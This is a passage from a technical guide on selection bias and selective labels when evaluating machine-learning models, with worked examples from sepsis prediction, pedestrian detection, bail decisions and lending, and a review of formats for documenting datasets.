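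The cause is less clear for the Epic Sepsis Model. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. They measured an AUC of 0.63, while the developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all stays.

The model's narrow training data may have contributed to the discrepancy. But the developer had also defined sepsis differently, and the AUC rose to 0.80 when Wong and colleagues included scores from up to three hours after the onset of sepsis. Much of the discrepancy could therefore come from counting predictions made after doctors had begun to respond, which would be a problem even in a representative sample.

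The pedestrian audits allow a similar comparison between places. By day, CSP missed 29% of adults across the four datasets that Li and colleagues used, but 56% of lighter-skinned pedestrians in BDD100K, which comes from American streets. CSP's narrow German training data could explain the difference. Harder images alone do not, because the pedestrians with skin-colour labels were large and clearly visible, and Cascade R-CNN missed about 5% in both cases. Wilson and colleagues mention that the boxes in BDD100K often include a person's umbrella or suitcase, which is another possible reason. A detector that draws its box around the body alone might fail the overlap test despite having found the person. Cascade R-CNN's low miss rate suggests that this was not the main problem, but confirming the cause would require retraining CSP on more varied data.

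Engineers can often narrow down why a model does worse at a new site by comparing its error rates on the same slices at both sites. Suppose the pedestrian detector misses 2.9% of pedestrians in its original test set, where 5% appear at night, and 10.4% in a new city, where 30% do. Its daytime miss rate is 2% in both places, but its night-time miss rate is 20% in the original test set and 30% in the new city. With the old miss rates, the new mix of day and night would give an overall rate of 7.4%, so the mix accounts for 4.5 of the 7.5 additional points. The other three points come from something that makes the new city's nights harder, such as dimmer street lamps, a different camera or clothing that the training data lacked. The engineers can test the camera's effect by recording the same street with both cameras, and the effect of clothing by labelling it and comparing people who are dressed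 alike.

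## When the missing cases have no recorded outcome

Testing a model at a new site works only if someone knows the correct answers there. For many kinds of cases, nobody knows them, because an earlier decision determined which outcomes anyone could observe.

An emergency department sees many patients who might have acute coronary syndrome, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle. Doctors thread a catheter to the heart's arteries to examine them directly, but only in patients they strongly suspect have the condition, so the other patients' records lack this evidence. American court records have the same gap. A judge decides whether a defendant awaits trial at home or in jail, and only a released defendant can miss a court date or commit another crime outside jail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) therefore had no outcomes for jailed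 defendants when it compared an algorithm with New York's judges.

Outcomes are called *selective labels* when they exist only for the cases an earlier decision let through. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from child welfare, hiring, credit, tax audits and content moderation. The decision can also have several steps. In an example from *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), a judge may set bail, which the defendant then pays or fails to pay. The defendants without outcomes therefore include people who couldn't afford bail as well as people the judge thought were dangerous.

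According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), a model trained on selective labels estimates the chance of an outcome only among people whom a human had already singled out. Its users want that estimate for everyone with the same recorded characteristics.

### Two worlds with identical records

Suppose 1,000 patients arrive at a hospital with chest pain, and doctors test 600 of them and find that 60 are ill. The hospital's records would be the same whether only 16 of the 400 untested patients were ill, because the doctors chose well whom to test, or 200 were ill, because the doctors overlooked an unusual form of the disease.

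A statistical test is a calculation on the records, so it cannot tell these worlds apart. If it raises a false alarm in the first world 5% of the time, it will raise an alarm in the second world 5% of the time too. The reason is visible when the true risk for patients with inputs x is split into a tested and an untested part:

P(y=1 | x) = P(S=1 | x) × P(y=1 | x, S=1) + P(S=0 | x) × P(y=1 | x, S=0)

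Here S = 1 means the record contains an outcome. The records provide everything except the last factor, the risk among untested patients. If doctors had tested on the recorded inputs alone, tested and untested patients with the same inputs would have the same risk, but no one can confirm this from the records. The destroyed crash recorders described earlier are an even harder case because the inputs are missing too.

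### When the model ranks patients backwards

Missing outcomes can also reverse a model's ranking, so that it gives the lowest scores to the people at highest risk. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) studies how this happens in models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Some forms of acute coronary syndrome change the ECG, and others may leave it normal. Doctors can still suspect the forms that don't show on the ECG from symptoms or blood tests, which the model doesn't receive.

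In a hypothetical example, 10% of patients have a hidden form, whatever their ECG looks like. Visible forms affect 5% of patients with a normal ECG and 25% of those with an abnormal one. Doctors test 90% of all patients with an abnormal ECG. Among patients with a normal ECG, they test 80% of those with hidden disease, who look unwell, and 10% of the rest:

| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
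| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ill | 150 (15%) | 350 (35%) |
| Tested | 170 | 900 |
| Ill among the tested | 85 (50%) | 315 (35%) |
| Ill among the untested | 65 of 830 (7.8%) | 35 of 100 (35%) |

A model trained on the tested patients will learn to predict a higher risk for those with a normal ECG. That is correct for tested patients, but among untested patients a normal ECG means a lower risk. This is collider bias again, since the ECG and the doctors' other information both influence who gets a test.

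Schubert and colleagues found a similar reversal in hospital data. They trained three models on patients who had undergone catheterisation, to predict who would receive a stent or bypass within ten days. The AUC among such patients was 0.740 to 0.770. They then applied the models to 65,854 emergency visits without catheterisation or a stress test. These patients had no definite diagnosis, so the researchers checked whether they had a major cardiac event within 30 days. The AUC for this outcome was 0.381 to 0.478, worse than guessing.

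In a second experiment, they trained models on Chinese patients who had all undergone angiography, then applied them to the same untested visits. The models for three kinds of heart attack had AUCs between 0.680 and 0.709. The model for unstable angina, which can occur without any change in the ECG, had an AUC of 0.310.

Selection may not fully explain the reversal. A stent is a different outcome from a cardiac event, and patients too frail for a stent might be the most likely to die. The angina model may also have learned to recognise heart attacks as a sign that a patient did not have angina, which would reverse its ranking even without selection. But Schubert and colleagues also produced the reversal in a simulation in which they knew every probability. Weighting the tested patients by their chance of being tested prevented the reversal only when the weights used the doctors' extra information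 as well as the model's inputs.

### Worst-case bounds

The records still limit what the true rate of illness can be. Of the 1,000 patients with chest pain, 60 are known to be ill. The true rate is 60/1,000 = 6% if none of the 400 untested patients is ill, and 460/1,000 = 46% if all of them are. These are *worst-case bounds*, often named after the economist Charles Manski. The gap between them, 40 percentage points, equals the share of patients without a recorded outcome, so only recording more outcomes can narrow it.

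The same method gives bounds for a model's performance. Suppose a model raises an alarm for 48 of the 60 patients known to be ill, a miss rate of 20%. It also raises an alarm for 40 of the 400 untested patients. In the best case, those 40 are ill and the other 360 are healthy, so the model misses 12 of 100 ill patients. In the worst case, the 40 are healthy and the 360 are ill, so it misses 372 of 420. The true miss rate is therefore between 12% and 89%. A developer who reports 20% is assuming that the untested patients resemble the tested ones.

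Bounds this wide seldom settle whether a model is safe, but they show how much of any more precise claim comes from assumptions.

### Auditing a random sample

The most reliable way to narrow the bounds is to find out the outcomes of some unlabelled cases, chosen at random. Suppose the hospital tests 100 of the 400 untested patients and finds that 30 are ill. About 30% of the 400, or 120 patients, are then probably ill, which makes 180 of the 1,000, or 18%. The standard error is

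0.4 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) = 1.8 percentage points

so the 95% interval runs from roughly 14% to 22%. A hundred tests have reduced a range of 40 points to about eight.

The audit also reveals the selection, because 30% of the patients doctors didn't test were ill, compared with 10% of those they chose to test. This difference doesn't show that the outcomes are missing not at random, because the untested patients might be older. The hospital can check this by comparing audited patients with tested patients of the same age and symptoms.

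The audit has to be random, because if doctors choose which 100 patients to test, the result describes another selected group. Refusals also make the estimate less certain. If ten of the 100 patients decline and 27 of the other 90 are ill, the rate in the audit sample is between 27% and 37%, and the estimate for all 1,000 patients is between 16.8% and 20.8%, before accounting for sampling error.

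### Sensitivity analysis

When an audit is impossible, developers can state how different they think the unlabelled cases might be and calculate what follows. In the example, 10% of the tested patients are ill, which is odds of 1 to 9. The table assumes that the odds among untested patients differ from this by at most a given factor, in either direction:

| Largest factor allowed | Possible rate among all 1,000 patients |
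|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 10% |
| 2 | 8.1% to 13.3% |
| 3 | 7.4% to 16.0% |
| 5 | 6.9% to 20.3% |
| No limit | 6% to 46% |

This is a *sensitivity analysis*, which shows how strong the selection would have to be to change a conclusion. If the model is acceptable only while fewer than 16% of patients are ill, the conclusion holds for factors up to three. The audit's result of 30% corresponds to a factor of almost four, so a team that had considered three a cautious limit would have been wrong.

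Analysts cannot calculate the right factor from the records. Liu and colleagues criticise such parameters as ad hoc and warn that they can make the bounds too loose to be useful. Their own upper bound requires data from the target population on some of the variables that drive selection, and averages and variances for the rest. It weights cases by the known variables and assumes the worst case for the others.

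Suppose the pedestrian detector misses 2% of people by day and, at night, 10% under street lamps and 40% on unlit roads. The engineers know that 30% of pedestrians appear at night, but not what share of them are on unlit roads. The bound would be at least 0.70 × 2% + 0.30 × 40% = 13.4%. This bound is valid only if the dataset records every variable that links selection to the outcome. In the hospital example, a doctor's unrecorded impression that a patient looks ill would violate that condition.

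### Heckman's two equations

The economist James Heckman proposed a different solution in 1979. Wages are a classic example, because researchers observe them only for people who have a job. Heckman's model has one equation for whether an outcome is observed and another for the outcome itself. It allows the unmeasured influences on the two to be correlated, and assumes that they follow a joint normal distribution, the two-dimensional bell curve. For people with the same characteristics, this gives

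average among the observed = true average + c × λ

The number λ depends only on the share of people observed. It is 0 when everyone is observed, about 0.35 when 80% are, and about 0.80 when 50% are. The constant c measures how strongly selection and outcome are linked. To separate c from the true average, researchers need a variable that changes who is observed but does not directly affect the outcome.

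Distance from the hospital might be such a variable. Suppose doctors test 80% of patients who live nearby and 50% of those who live far away, which makes λ 0.35 for the nearby group and 0.80 for the distant group. Suppose also that a blood marker averages 53.5 among the tested nearby patients and 58.0 among the tested distant ones. Dividing the difference in averages, 4.5, by the difference in λ, 0.45, gives c = 10. The true average is then 53.5 − 10 × 0.35 = 50, lower than in either tested group.

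The method's accuracy depends on the assumption about distance. If people who live far away are older and their true average is two points higher, only 2.5 points of the difference come from selection. The true averages would then be about 51.5 and 53.5, but the method would still report 50. Without a variable like distance, the result depends entirely on the assumed bell curve, which cannot be fully verified from the observed cases. Chauhan and colleagues add that Heckman's method applies only to linear regression. Statisticians have since extended it to yes-or-no outcomes, but it does not transfer easily to a neural network that processes images.

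### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Researchers can use the fact that different people make different decisions about similar cases. Suppose two judges are each randomly assigned 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 miss their court date. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 140 miss theirs. To compare an algorithm with the strict judge, researchers take the 900 defendants the lenient judge released and remove the 100 that the algorithm rates riskiest, as if it had jailed them. If 60 of those 100 missed their court date, then 120 of the remaining 800 did, which is 20 fewer than under the strict judge.

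Every outcome in this comparison is on record. Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced this method, called *contraction*, in 2017. It works even if judges see things that the records omit, but it provides no information about the 100 defendants whom the lenient judge jailed. It also requires the two caseloads to be alike and lenient judges to have no special skill at spotting dangerous defendants. If they had such skill, the defendants they released would be unusually safe, and the algorithm would look better than it is.

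Kleinberg and colleagues applied this reasoning to 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Within the same court and period, which judge heard a case depended largely on who was working that day. Stricter judges jailed defendants at a rate 13.0 percentage points higher than the most lenient fifth of judges did, and their rate of missed court dates was 18.7% lower. Jailing people in order of the algorithm's predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction with an increase of 6.3 points. Kleinberg and colleagues also report evidence that the lenient judges were not especially good at screening defendants.

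Their most quoted result, which needs more assumptions, is an estimate that an algorithm deciding every case could have cut missed court dates by 24.7% without jailing more people. Such an algorithm would release some people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers filled in the missing outcomes from released defendants with similar records. They acknowledge that treating the two groups as alike is a strong assumption, but they found similar results even when they assumed quite large unrecorded differences. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory. If the decision-maker has information that the algorithm lacks, the records generally give only a range for the algorithm's performance. An exact figure requires that outcomes be missing at random and that every kind of case have some chance of release.

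The New York result doesn't extend to every risk tool. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes another study in which recommendations from the PSA, a risk score, had a higher error rate than judges deciding alone.

Agreement among experts can also stand in for missing outcomes. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes treating a case as negative when experts would almost always reject it, and learning from recorded outcomes for the other cases. This is reasonable if the experts are right, but if every doctor overlooks the same unusual form of a disease, the method turns their shared mistake into training labels.

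### Reading recoverability from a causal graph

A causal graph shows variables as points and direct effects as arrows. Researchers add the selection variable S to the graph and ask whether the quantity they want can still be calculated from the selected data. Judea Pearl introduced this idea, called *recoverability*, in 2012, as *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (2025) recounts. Elias Bareinboim and others developed it further.

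The first section gave the basic rule that P(y | x) is recoverable when S and y are independent given x. When they are not, additional data can sometimes help. Suppose that among 1,000 patients with a normal ECG, 200 have severe pain, and 40% of these are ill, compared with 5% of the other 800. Doctors test 90% of the patients in severe pain and 10% of the rest. Of the 260 they test, 76 are ill, or 29%. If pain is the only link between testing and illness, and the hospital has recorded it for all 1,000 patients, the true rate follows from

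0.20 × 40% + 0.80 × 5% = 12%

For other graphs, no such calculation exists. *Causal inference to detect selection bias in road safety epidemiology* (2016) examines three graphs for road-safety data, and none meets the standard conditions for recovering the causal effect. In two of them, the outcome influences which cases enter the data. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) concludes that the causal effect in a standard model of women's wages also cannot be recovered without stronger assumptions about the form of the equations, such as Heckman's.

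A causal graph makes the assumptions explicit, so a doctor can object that testing also depends on how pale a patient looks. But the graph doesn't prove that the assumptions are true. Leaving out an arrow from an unrecorded variable assumes that the variable has no direct effect, and the selected data often fit the graph equally well with or without that arrow.

### Traces of selection in the data

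Some selection does leave a pattern in the recorded variables. *Detecting and Identifying Selection Structure in Sequential Data* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses the order of events to find it. For example, a delivery company might log rain in the morning, roadworks at noon and delay in the evening for each trip. Roadworks cause delays and occur independently of rain. If rain also causes delays and the log includes every trip, rain and roadworks are unrelated across the log but related among trips with the same delay. If rain has no effect on delays but the company kept only the trips with rain or a delay, rain and roadworks are related across the log but unrelated among trips with the same delay. These patterns are opposite, so a large enough log can distinguish the two explanations.

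This doesn't contradict the example of the two worlds, because the method's assumptions rule out the cases in which the data would look the same. The method assumes that each act of selection depends on at least two recorded variables, that later events don't influence earlier ones, and that the graph meets several conditions on which variables are connected. Zheng and colleagues first prove their result assuming no hidden common causes, then allow some under further conditions. They tested the method on artificial data and on music. The method could not detect that doctors had overlooked an unrecorded illness. An earlier method by Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2023) detects whether a dataset as a whole has selection bias, but it assumes particular forms for the distributions.

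Qiu, Montagna and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Under Hard Selection Bias*, consider data with a sharp cut-off, such as a log that keeps every trip below a certain speed and none above it. Inside the cut-off, selection multiplies the density of the data by a constant, which leaves the slope of its logarithm unchanged. They aim to use this slope to work out which variables cause which despite selection, without knowing where the cut-off lies. The method assumes that each variable equals a function of its causes plus independent noise, and it fails if all the relations are linear and the noise follows a bell curve. Selection must also be all or nothing, because a gradually varying chance of selection would change the slope. The method does not test for selection or show what lies beyond the cut-off.

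### When the model chooses its own training data

After deployment, a model's decisions can determine which outcomes get recorded. A bank that lends only to applicants with high scores learns only whether those applicants repay. If it retrains the model on those outcomes, the data won't show which rejected applicants would have repaid.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves with a small example that retraining only on accepted applicants can strengthen a model's mistaken preference for one group. Suppose 900 of 1,000 loan applicants belong to group A and 100 to group B, and all of them would repay. The model has a single adjustable number, which can only raise group B's predicted chance of repayment and lower group A's by the same amount. If every applicant's outcome were recorded, the best setting would give both groups 50%. But if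 the first model favours group B even slightly, the bank accepts only group B, and all its borrowers repay. Retraining on those borrowers then pushes the setting to its limit, for example to 95% for group B and 5% for group A. The bank's records show no defaults, although it rejects 900 people who would have repaid.

Valdrighi and colleagues keep the rejected applicants in the training data. For accepted applicants, the bank uses the recorded outcome. For each rejected applicant, it assumes a range for the probability of repayment, and it trains the model to minimize an upper limit on the expected error. The researchers prove that the resulting model stays within a certain distance of the one that complete data would produce, and that this distance shrinks as the ranges narrow. In a simulated lending system, their model performed almost as well as one retrained with every outcome. A real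 bank would have to justify any range narrower than 0% to 100%.

The same loop can occur with the pedestrian detector. To save money, its engineers might send annotators only the images in which the current detector reports a person. The annotators would remove false alarms but never see the people the detector missed. Each new version would raise fewer false alarms, but the misses would stay in the discarded images, so the measured miss rate would be zero.

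### The cost of finding out

A random audit of the pedestrian detector endangers nobody, because annotators only look at images in which it found no one. But missed pedestrians are rare. Suppose a million images contain no detection, and in 5,000 of them a laser sensor registered an upright object. The engineers could label 500 of these and 1,000 of the remaining 995,000. If 15 of the 500 show a missed pedestrian, about 150 of the 5,000 probably do. Even if none of the 1,000 do, there could still be about 3,000 such images among the 995,000, so the engineers may need to label a much larger sample of the images with no laser reading.

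Other audits put people at risk. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, observes that high stakes make careful evaluation both essential and more complicated. An extra medical test might find 30 ill patients whom doctors would have missed, but also lead to 70 unnecessary procedures, which can cause injury. Releasing 100 randomly chosen defendants whom judges wanted to jail could lead to 30 additional crimes against people who never agreed to take part in the audit. Jailing people whom an audit would have shown to be harmless also hurts them, but that harm never appears in the data.

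A smaller audit does less harm and can still be informative. If six of 20 audited patients are ill, instead of auditing 100, the estimate is again 18% and the interval is roughly 10% to 26%, narrower than the original 6% to 46%. Auditors can also limit random choices to borderline cases, where experts disagree and either decision is defensible. The result then applies only to those cases, and the most dangerous errors may be among the cases everyone considered clear. Checking death registers or later hospital visits exposes nobody to an extra procedure, but these sources record only some of the missed illnesses.

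Random audits are sometimes unacceptable. After a cardiac arrest, for example, doctors may withdraw life support because they expect no recovery, and nobody can then learn whether the patient would have recovered. A model trained on such records can learn that these patients always die, and its predictions can then encourage doctors to withdraw life support from similar patients. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) evaluates such models separately on patients whose outcome is known and on patients for whom experts had to estimate what would have happened with continued treatment. Using these estimates is better than leaving the second group out of the evaluation, but the experts may share the pessimism that led doctors to withdraw treatment.

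## Acting on a detected bias and documenting it

Once engineers have found a bias, they can collect more data, reweight the data they have, restrict the system's use, have it decline some cases, or release it and monitor the results. They also have to document their choice in enough detail for someone else to judge it.

### From a finding to a priority

The harm from a gap depends on how often the affected cases occur in use, how often the model gets them wrong and how badly people are hurt when it does. Multiplying the three gives a rough order of priority. Suppose that 20% of the pedestrians a car meets are out at night under street lamps and 10% are on unlit roads, with the miss rates of 10% and 40% from the earlier example. Suppose also that most misses end harmlessly because the driver brakes, but that injuries are more common on unlit roads, where cars go faster. For a million pedestrians,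 this gives:

| | Pedestrians | Miss rate | Misses | Serious injuries per 1,000 misses | Serious injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 700,000 | 2% | 14,000 | 1 | 14 |
| Night, street lamps | 200,000 | 10% | 20,000 | 2 | 40 |
| Night, unlit road | 100,000 | 40% | 40,000 | 10 | 400 |

Unlit roads account for 10% of the pedestrians and 88% of the serious injuries. Halving the miss rate there would prevent 200 injuries, while a perfect daytime detector would prevent 14.

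The error rate is usually the least certain of the three estimates, because the neglected condition has few test cases. If the 40% came from four misses among ten pedestrians, the true rate could be from 12% to 74%, and the number of injuries from 120 to 740. That condition would still come first, since even 120 injuries is more than the other two rows combined. If a condition has no test cases, the cautious assumption is that the detector misses everyone.

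Some findings need no action. Chauhan and colleagues recommend that developers always train an uncorrected model as well and compare its performance on the study data and on the target population. If it does better on the target population than on the study data, they take this as a sign that the bias is harmless and that correcting it would only reduce accuracy. Developers need outcome data from the target population for this comparison, and they should make it separately for each group, because a good average can hide poor performance in one of them.

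### Collecting data or weighting it

Collecting more data is the only response that gives the model new examples of the neglected condition. It is usually the best choice when that condition is certain to occur in use and engineers can record it before release. Its drawbacks are cost, delay and the risk of a new selection bias, such as the one caused by the hired volunteers' reflective vests. Tan, Shen and Chen's hospital experiments showed that extra data from another source may not help the group it was meant for. Engineers should therefore retest the weak slice after each new batch.

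Weighting needs no new recordings. It is most useful for correcting an average measured on a skewed test set, but it makes that average less precise. The usual measure of the loss is the *effective sample size*:

effective size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images with one pedestrian each, 950 by day and 50 at night, and is weighted to the real frequencies of 70% and 30%. As calculated earlier, each daytime image has a weight of 0.737 and each night image a weight of 6. The weights add up to 700 + 300 = 1,000, and their squares add up to 950 × 0.543 + 50 × 36 = 2,316. The effective size is the square of the first sum divided by the second, 1,000,000/2,316, or about 432. The 1,000 labelled images therefore give roughly the same precision as 432 images drawn at the real frequencies.

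Even that estimate is optimistic here, because the formula assumes that results vary equally in both groups. Misses vary much more at night, when the miss rate is 20% instead of 2%. The weighted miss rate of 7.4% has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, the same as a random sample of only 230 pedestrians would give. Adding 357 night images would bring the night share to 30% and make every weight equal to 1. The test set would grow by 36%, to 1,357 images, and its effective size would more than triple.

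Developers sometimes cap large weights to limit the loss of precision. With a cap of 3, the effective sample size rises from 432 to 748, but the estimated miss rate falls from 7.4% to 5.2% because night images again count for too little. A cap therefore narrows the margin of error but introduces a bias that the margin does not reflect.

Chauhan and colleagues note that weighting by the inverse of the selection probability can also make training unstable when some probabilities are very small, because the weights become extreme. If the dataset has no images of a condition, weighting cannot supply them.

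### Restricting the use or monitoring it

A restriction takes effect at once, and it is the right response when engineers cannot collect data on a condition in time and the car can detect that condition. It also removes any benefit the system provided in that condition. A detector that misses 20% of pedestrians at night still finds 80% of them. If it is a backup for an attentive driver, switching it off after dark would probably cause more injuries than leaving it on. If the car drives itself, or if drivers have come to rely on the braking, the same miss rate is a reason to forbid its use at night.

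Monitoring after release can reveal gaps that nobody listed and later changes. But people on the road bear the risk while the evidence accumulates, so monitoring is suitable when the remaining risk is already small. It also needs a random sample that includes images without a detection, because otherwise the annotators never see the missed pedestrians. With a random sample of about 110 pedestrians at night, the engineers would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 20% to 30%, if they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm.

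Developers should decide in advance what they will do if they detect a bias. For medical devices, the FDA can approve specified updates in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found such a plan for 28 of the 168 devices the agency authorised in 2024.

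### Identifying the patients a model is fit for

Chauhan and colleagues propose leaving the data uncorrected and using the model only for patients it is fit for. Their method starts from a study that recorded the characteristics of all its patients but the outcomes of only some, for example because the others dropped out. One neural network learns from all the patients to predict whether a patient's outcome is on record. Another learns from the patients with outcomes to predict the disease. For a new patient, the first network estimates whether the patient resembles those with outcomes. If so, the model makes a prediction, and if not, it refers the patient to a clinician. The two networks are separate in the version called T-Net, but in MT-Net they share their first layers, which helps when data are scarce.

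The researchers tested both versions on artificial data with 25 variables, on 70,692 responses to an American health survey (to predict diabetes) and on 20,352 Mexican patient records (to predict COVID-19). Nobody knows the outcomes of patients who actually dropped out, so the researchers simulated the selection. They varied the share of excluded patients and the share with the disease from 5% to 40% and repeated each setting ten times.

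Ignoring the bias lowered the AUC by an average of more than 7% on the artificial data, 2% on the COVID-19 data and 3% on the diabetes data, compared with a reference score for patients like those in the training data. Filling in the missing outcomes with estimates, a standard correction, gave a lower AUC than no correction on all three datasets, and two standard weighting methods did so on one dataset each. T-Net's AUC was within 0.002 of the reference on the COVID-19 data and 0.005 on the diabetes data.

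This comparison favours T-Net because the researchers scored it only on the patients it accepted, but scored most of the other methods on everyone. T-Net's disease network is the same as the uncorrected model's. On the artificial data, the three correction methods they examined more closely were also nearly perfect for patients like those in the training data, and close to guessing for the rest. T-Net's advantage therefore comes from excluding the difficult patients. This is useful if somebody else can treat them, but it doesn't show that T-Net predicts better than a weighted model for the same patients.

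The artificial data were also unusually difficult. One rule determined whether a patient had the disease, and a patient entered the training data only if a second, unrelated rule gave the opposite answer. A model could predict the disease perfectly among the included patients by reversing the second rule, but this shortcut would be wrong for every excluded patient. Real selection is rarely this extreme, which may be why the average losses on the two other datasets were smaller.

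The method works only if the recorded characteristics explain who was excluded. If patients dropped out because of a deterioration that nobody recorded, the selection network would accept similar patients, and the model would underestimate their risk. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge this assumption. They also discuss the ethical problem that declined patients may belong to groups that already receive poor care, and argue that referring them to a clinician does not make their care worse. Whether that is true depends on whether clinicians have time for them, and even then these patients do not benefit from the model.

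Applied to the pedestrian detector, the method would effectively rule out night driving. In the earlier flow table, a daytime pedestrian had a 54% chance of entering the dataset and a night pedestrian had a 6.7% chance. A system that declined every case with a chance below 50% would therefore decline all night pedestrians, who make up 30% of the total. A car travelling at 80 km/h cannot refer those cases to a person, as a medical system can refer them to a clinician. Reports on the accuracy of a system that can abstain should therefore also include how many cases it declines and what happens to them.

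### What a later reader needs

Whichever response the developers choose, others such as safety assessors, customers and new colleagues will have to judge it later. Many will use the data for a new purpose. One practitioner interviewed by Gopinath and colleagues described working with data that "was not created for how we use it". The researchers conclude that a record should provide evidence for a specific claim, such as "these images are adequate for testing the detector at night", because data that suits one use may not suit another.

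The record should begin with the target population, how often its important characteristics occur, and the source of those figures. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) follows the statisticians Kruskal and Mosteller in treating "representative sample" as a vague term that always needs to be specified. The paper recommends stating the original population, the purpose of the sampling and the method. It adds that a small dataset that does not represent the whole population can be good enough for some purposes.

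The developers should then record the source of the data and every filter applied to it, with the number of cases before and after each filter for each important condition. Nobody can reconstruct these counts later if the discarded cases have been deleted. The developers should also list the gaps they know of and every test they ran, including tests that found nothing. They should give the sample size of each test, since a test on 100 images can easily miss a serious gap.

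The last entries in the documentation are the residual risk and the name of the person who accepted it. Gopinath and colleagues found that teams could usually explain their own stage of the work, but often nobody was responsible for the whole chain from recording to model behaviour. A defect could then pass through several stages that each looked correct.

### Formats for documenting selection

Several groups have published formats for such records. The best known is the *datasheet*, which Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, modelled on the data sheets that accompany electronic components. Dataset creators should state whether the data are a sample from a larger set, what that set is, whether the sample represents it and how they verified this. If the sample is not representative, they should explain why. They should also describe the sampling strategy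 and any removal of cases during cleaning, and say whether the raw data still exist. They can do all of this without reporting how many cases each filter removed.

*Data Cards* (2022) describes a more flexible format, a summary that developers adapt to their dataset and readers. The template has fields for sampling and for inclusion and exclusion criteria. Because developers can customise it, two cards may differ in how much they include about how the data were selected.

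*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents the 29 STANDING Together recommendations, which draw on contributions from more than 350 people in 58 countries. Eighteen are for people who create datasets. They should explain how they sampled the data and how this may have affected its composition, which groups are missing and why, and where the collection may have excluded people. For example, a trial may under-represent people with impaired mobility because they are less able to attend an eligibility appointment. The other 11 are for people who use datasets. They should show that the dataset suits their product's intended population and report any group with too few patients.

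TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI apply to studies of medical prediction models, not to datasets. TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a checklist for researchers reporting such a study. PROBAST+AI (2025) helps reviewers judge whether the study is likely to be biased. It updates PROBAST, which, according to Chauhan and colleagues, includes the question of whether "all inclusions and exclusions of participants" were appropriate.

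| Format | Who completes it | Information on selection | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Dataset creators | Larger set, representativeness, sampling strategy, removed cases | Counts at each filter |
| Data card | Dataset creators | Sampling, inclusion and exclusion criteria | Fields that the creators left out |
| STANDING Together | Creators and users of health data | Origin, sampling, missing groups, exclusion, fit to the intended patients | Counts at each filter |
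| TRIPOD+AI | Authors of a prediction study | Data sources, eligibility criteria, numbers of participants through the study | A judgement on whether the selection was acceptable |
| PROBAST+AI | Reviewers | A judgement on data sources, inclusions and exclusions | Facts that the authors did not report |

These formats work best together, because reviewers can judge how data were selected only if someone has documented it. Chauhan and colleagues mention a review of 152 machine-learning studies that used the original PROBAST. In 63 of them, the study population either did not represent the target population or was not described well enough to tell. Because that figure combines both cases, it doesn't show how many of the studies were actually biased.

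None of the formats replaces a test. Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet is not proof of a dataset's composition. The creators of the pedestrian dataset could describe their working hours honestly without knowing how many people their blur filter removed.

### The EU's summary of training content

In the European Union, developers of general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of their training content, which is separate from the technical documentation required for high-risk systems. The European Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. Developers use it to list the types of data and their amounts in broad ranges, name the large public datasets they used, and state whether they used licensed, user-provided or synthetic data. For text and images copied from the web, they name their crawlers and list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken, with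 a shorter list for small companies. They also describe how they respected copyright reservations and removed illegal content.

The template serves mainly to help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest exercise their rights, and it omits the most important steps in data selection. Developers do not have to state how much each source contributed to the final mixture, how many pages each quality or language filter removed, or whose writing those pages contained. They can also leave the smaller domains unnamed, although rare dialects and specialised subjects may occur there.

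These omissions could have a large effect. C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb all come from the Common Crawl archive, so summaries for models trained on them could list similar domains. The summaries would omit the differences in filtering that probably allowed Mansour and Heckel's classifier to tell the collections apart. A hospital could not learn from the summary whether a language model had been trained on enough text in its patients' dialect.

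### How complete the documents are

Most studies of how complete documentation is concern medical AI and check whether the documents give patients' sex, age and race or ethnicity. Almarie and colleagues read the FDA's public summaries. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviews published tests of radiology products. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues, 2026) reviews the package inserts of products approved in Japan. Two reviews cover ophthalmology: *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* and *Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Reporting in Ophthalmology*.

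| Review | Sample | Sex or gender reported | Race or ethnicity reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almarie and colleagues | 168 devices authorised in the US in 2024 | 43.5% | 15.5% |
| Walston and colleagues | 545 tests of 252 radiology products | 81% (of the 453 tests not limited to one sex) | 8% |
| Kikuchi and colleagues | 20 radiology products in Japan | 0% | 15% (country only) |
| *Multi-Year Analysis* | Studies from 2020 to 2023 in highly cited eye journals | 58.6% | 35.8% |
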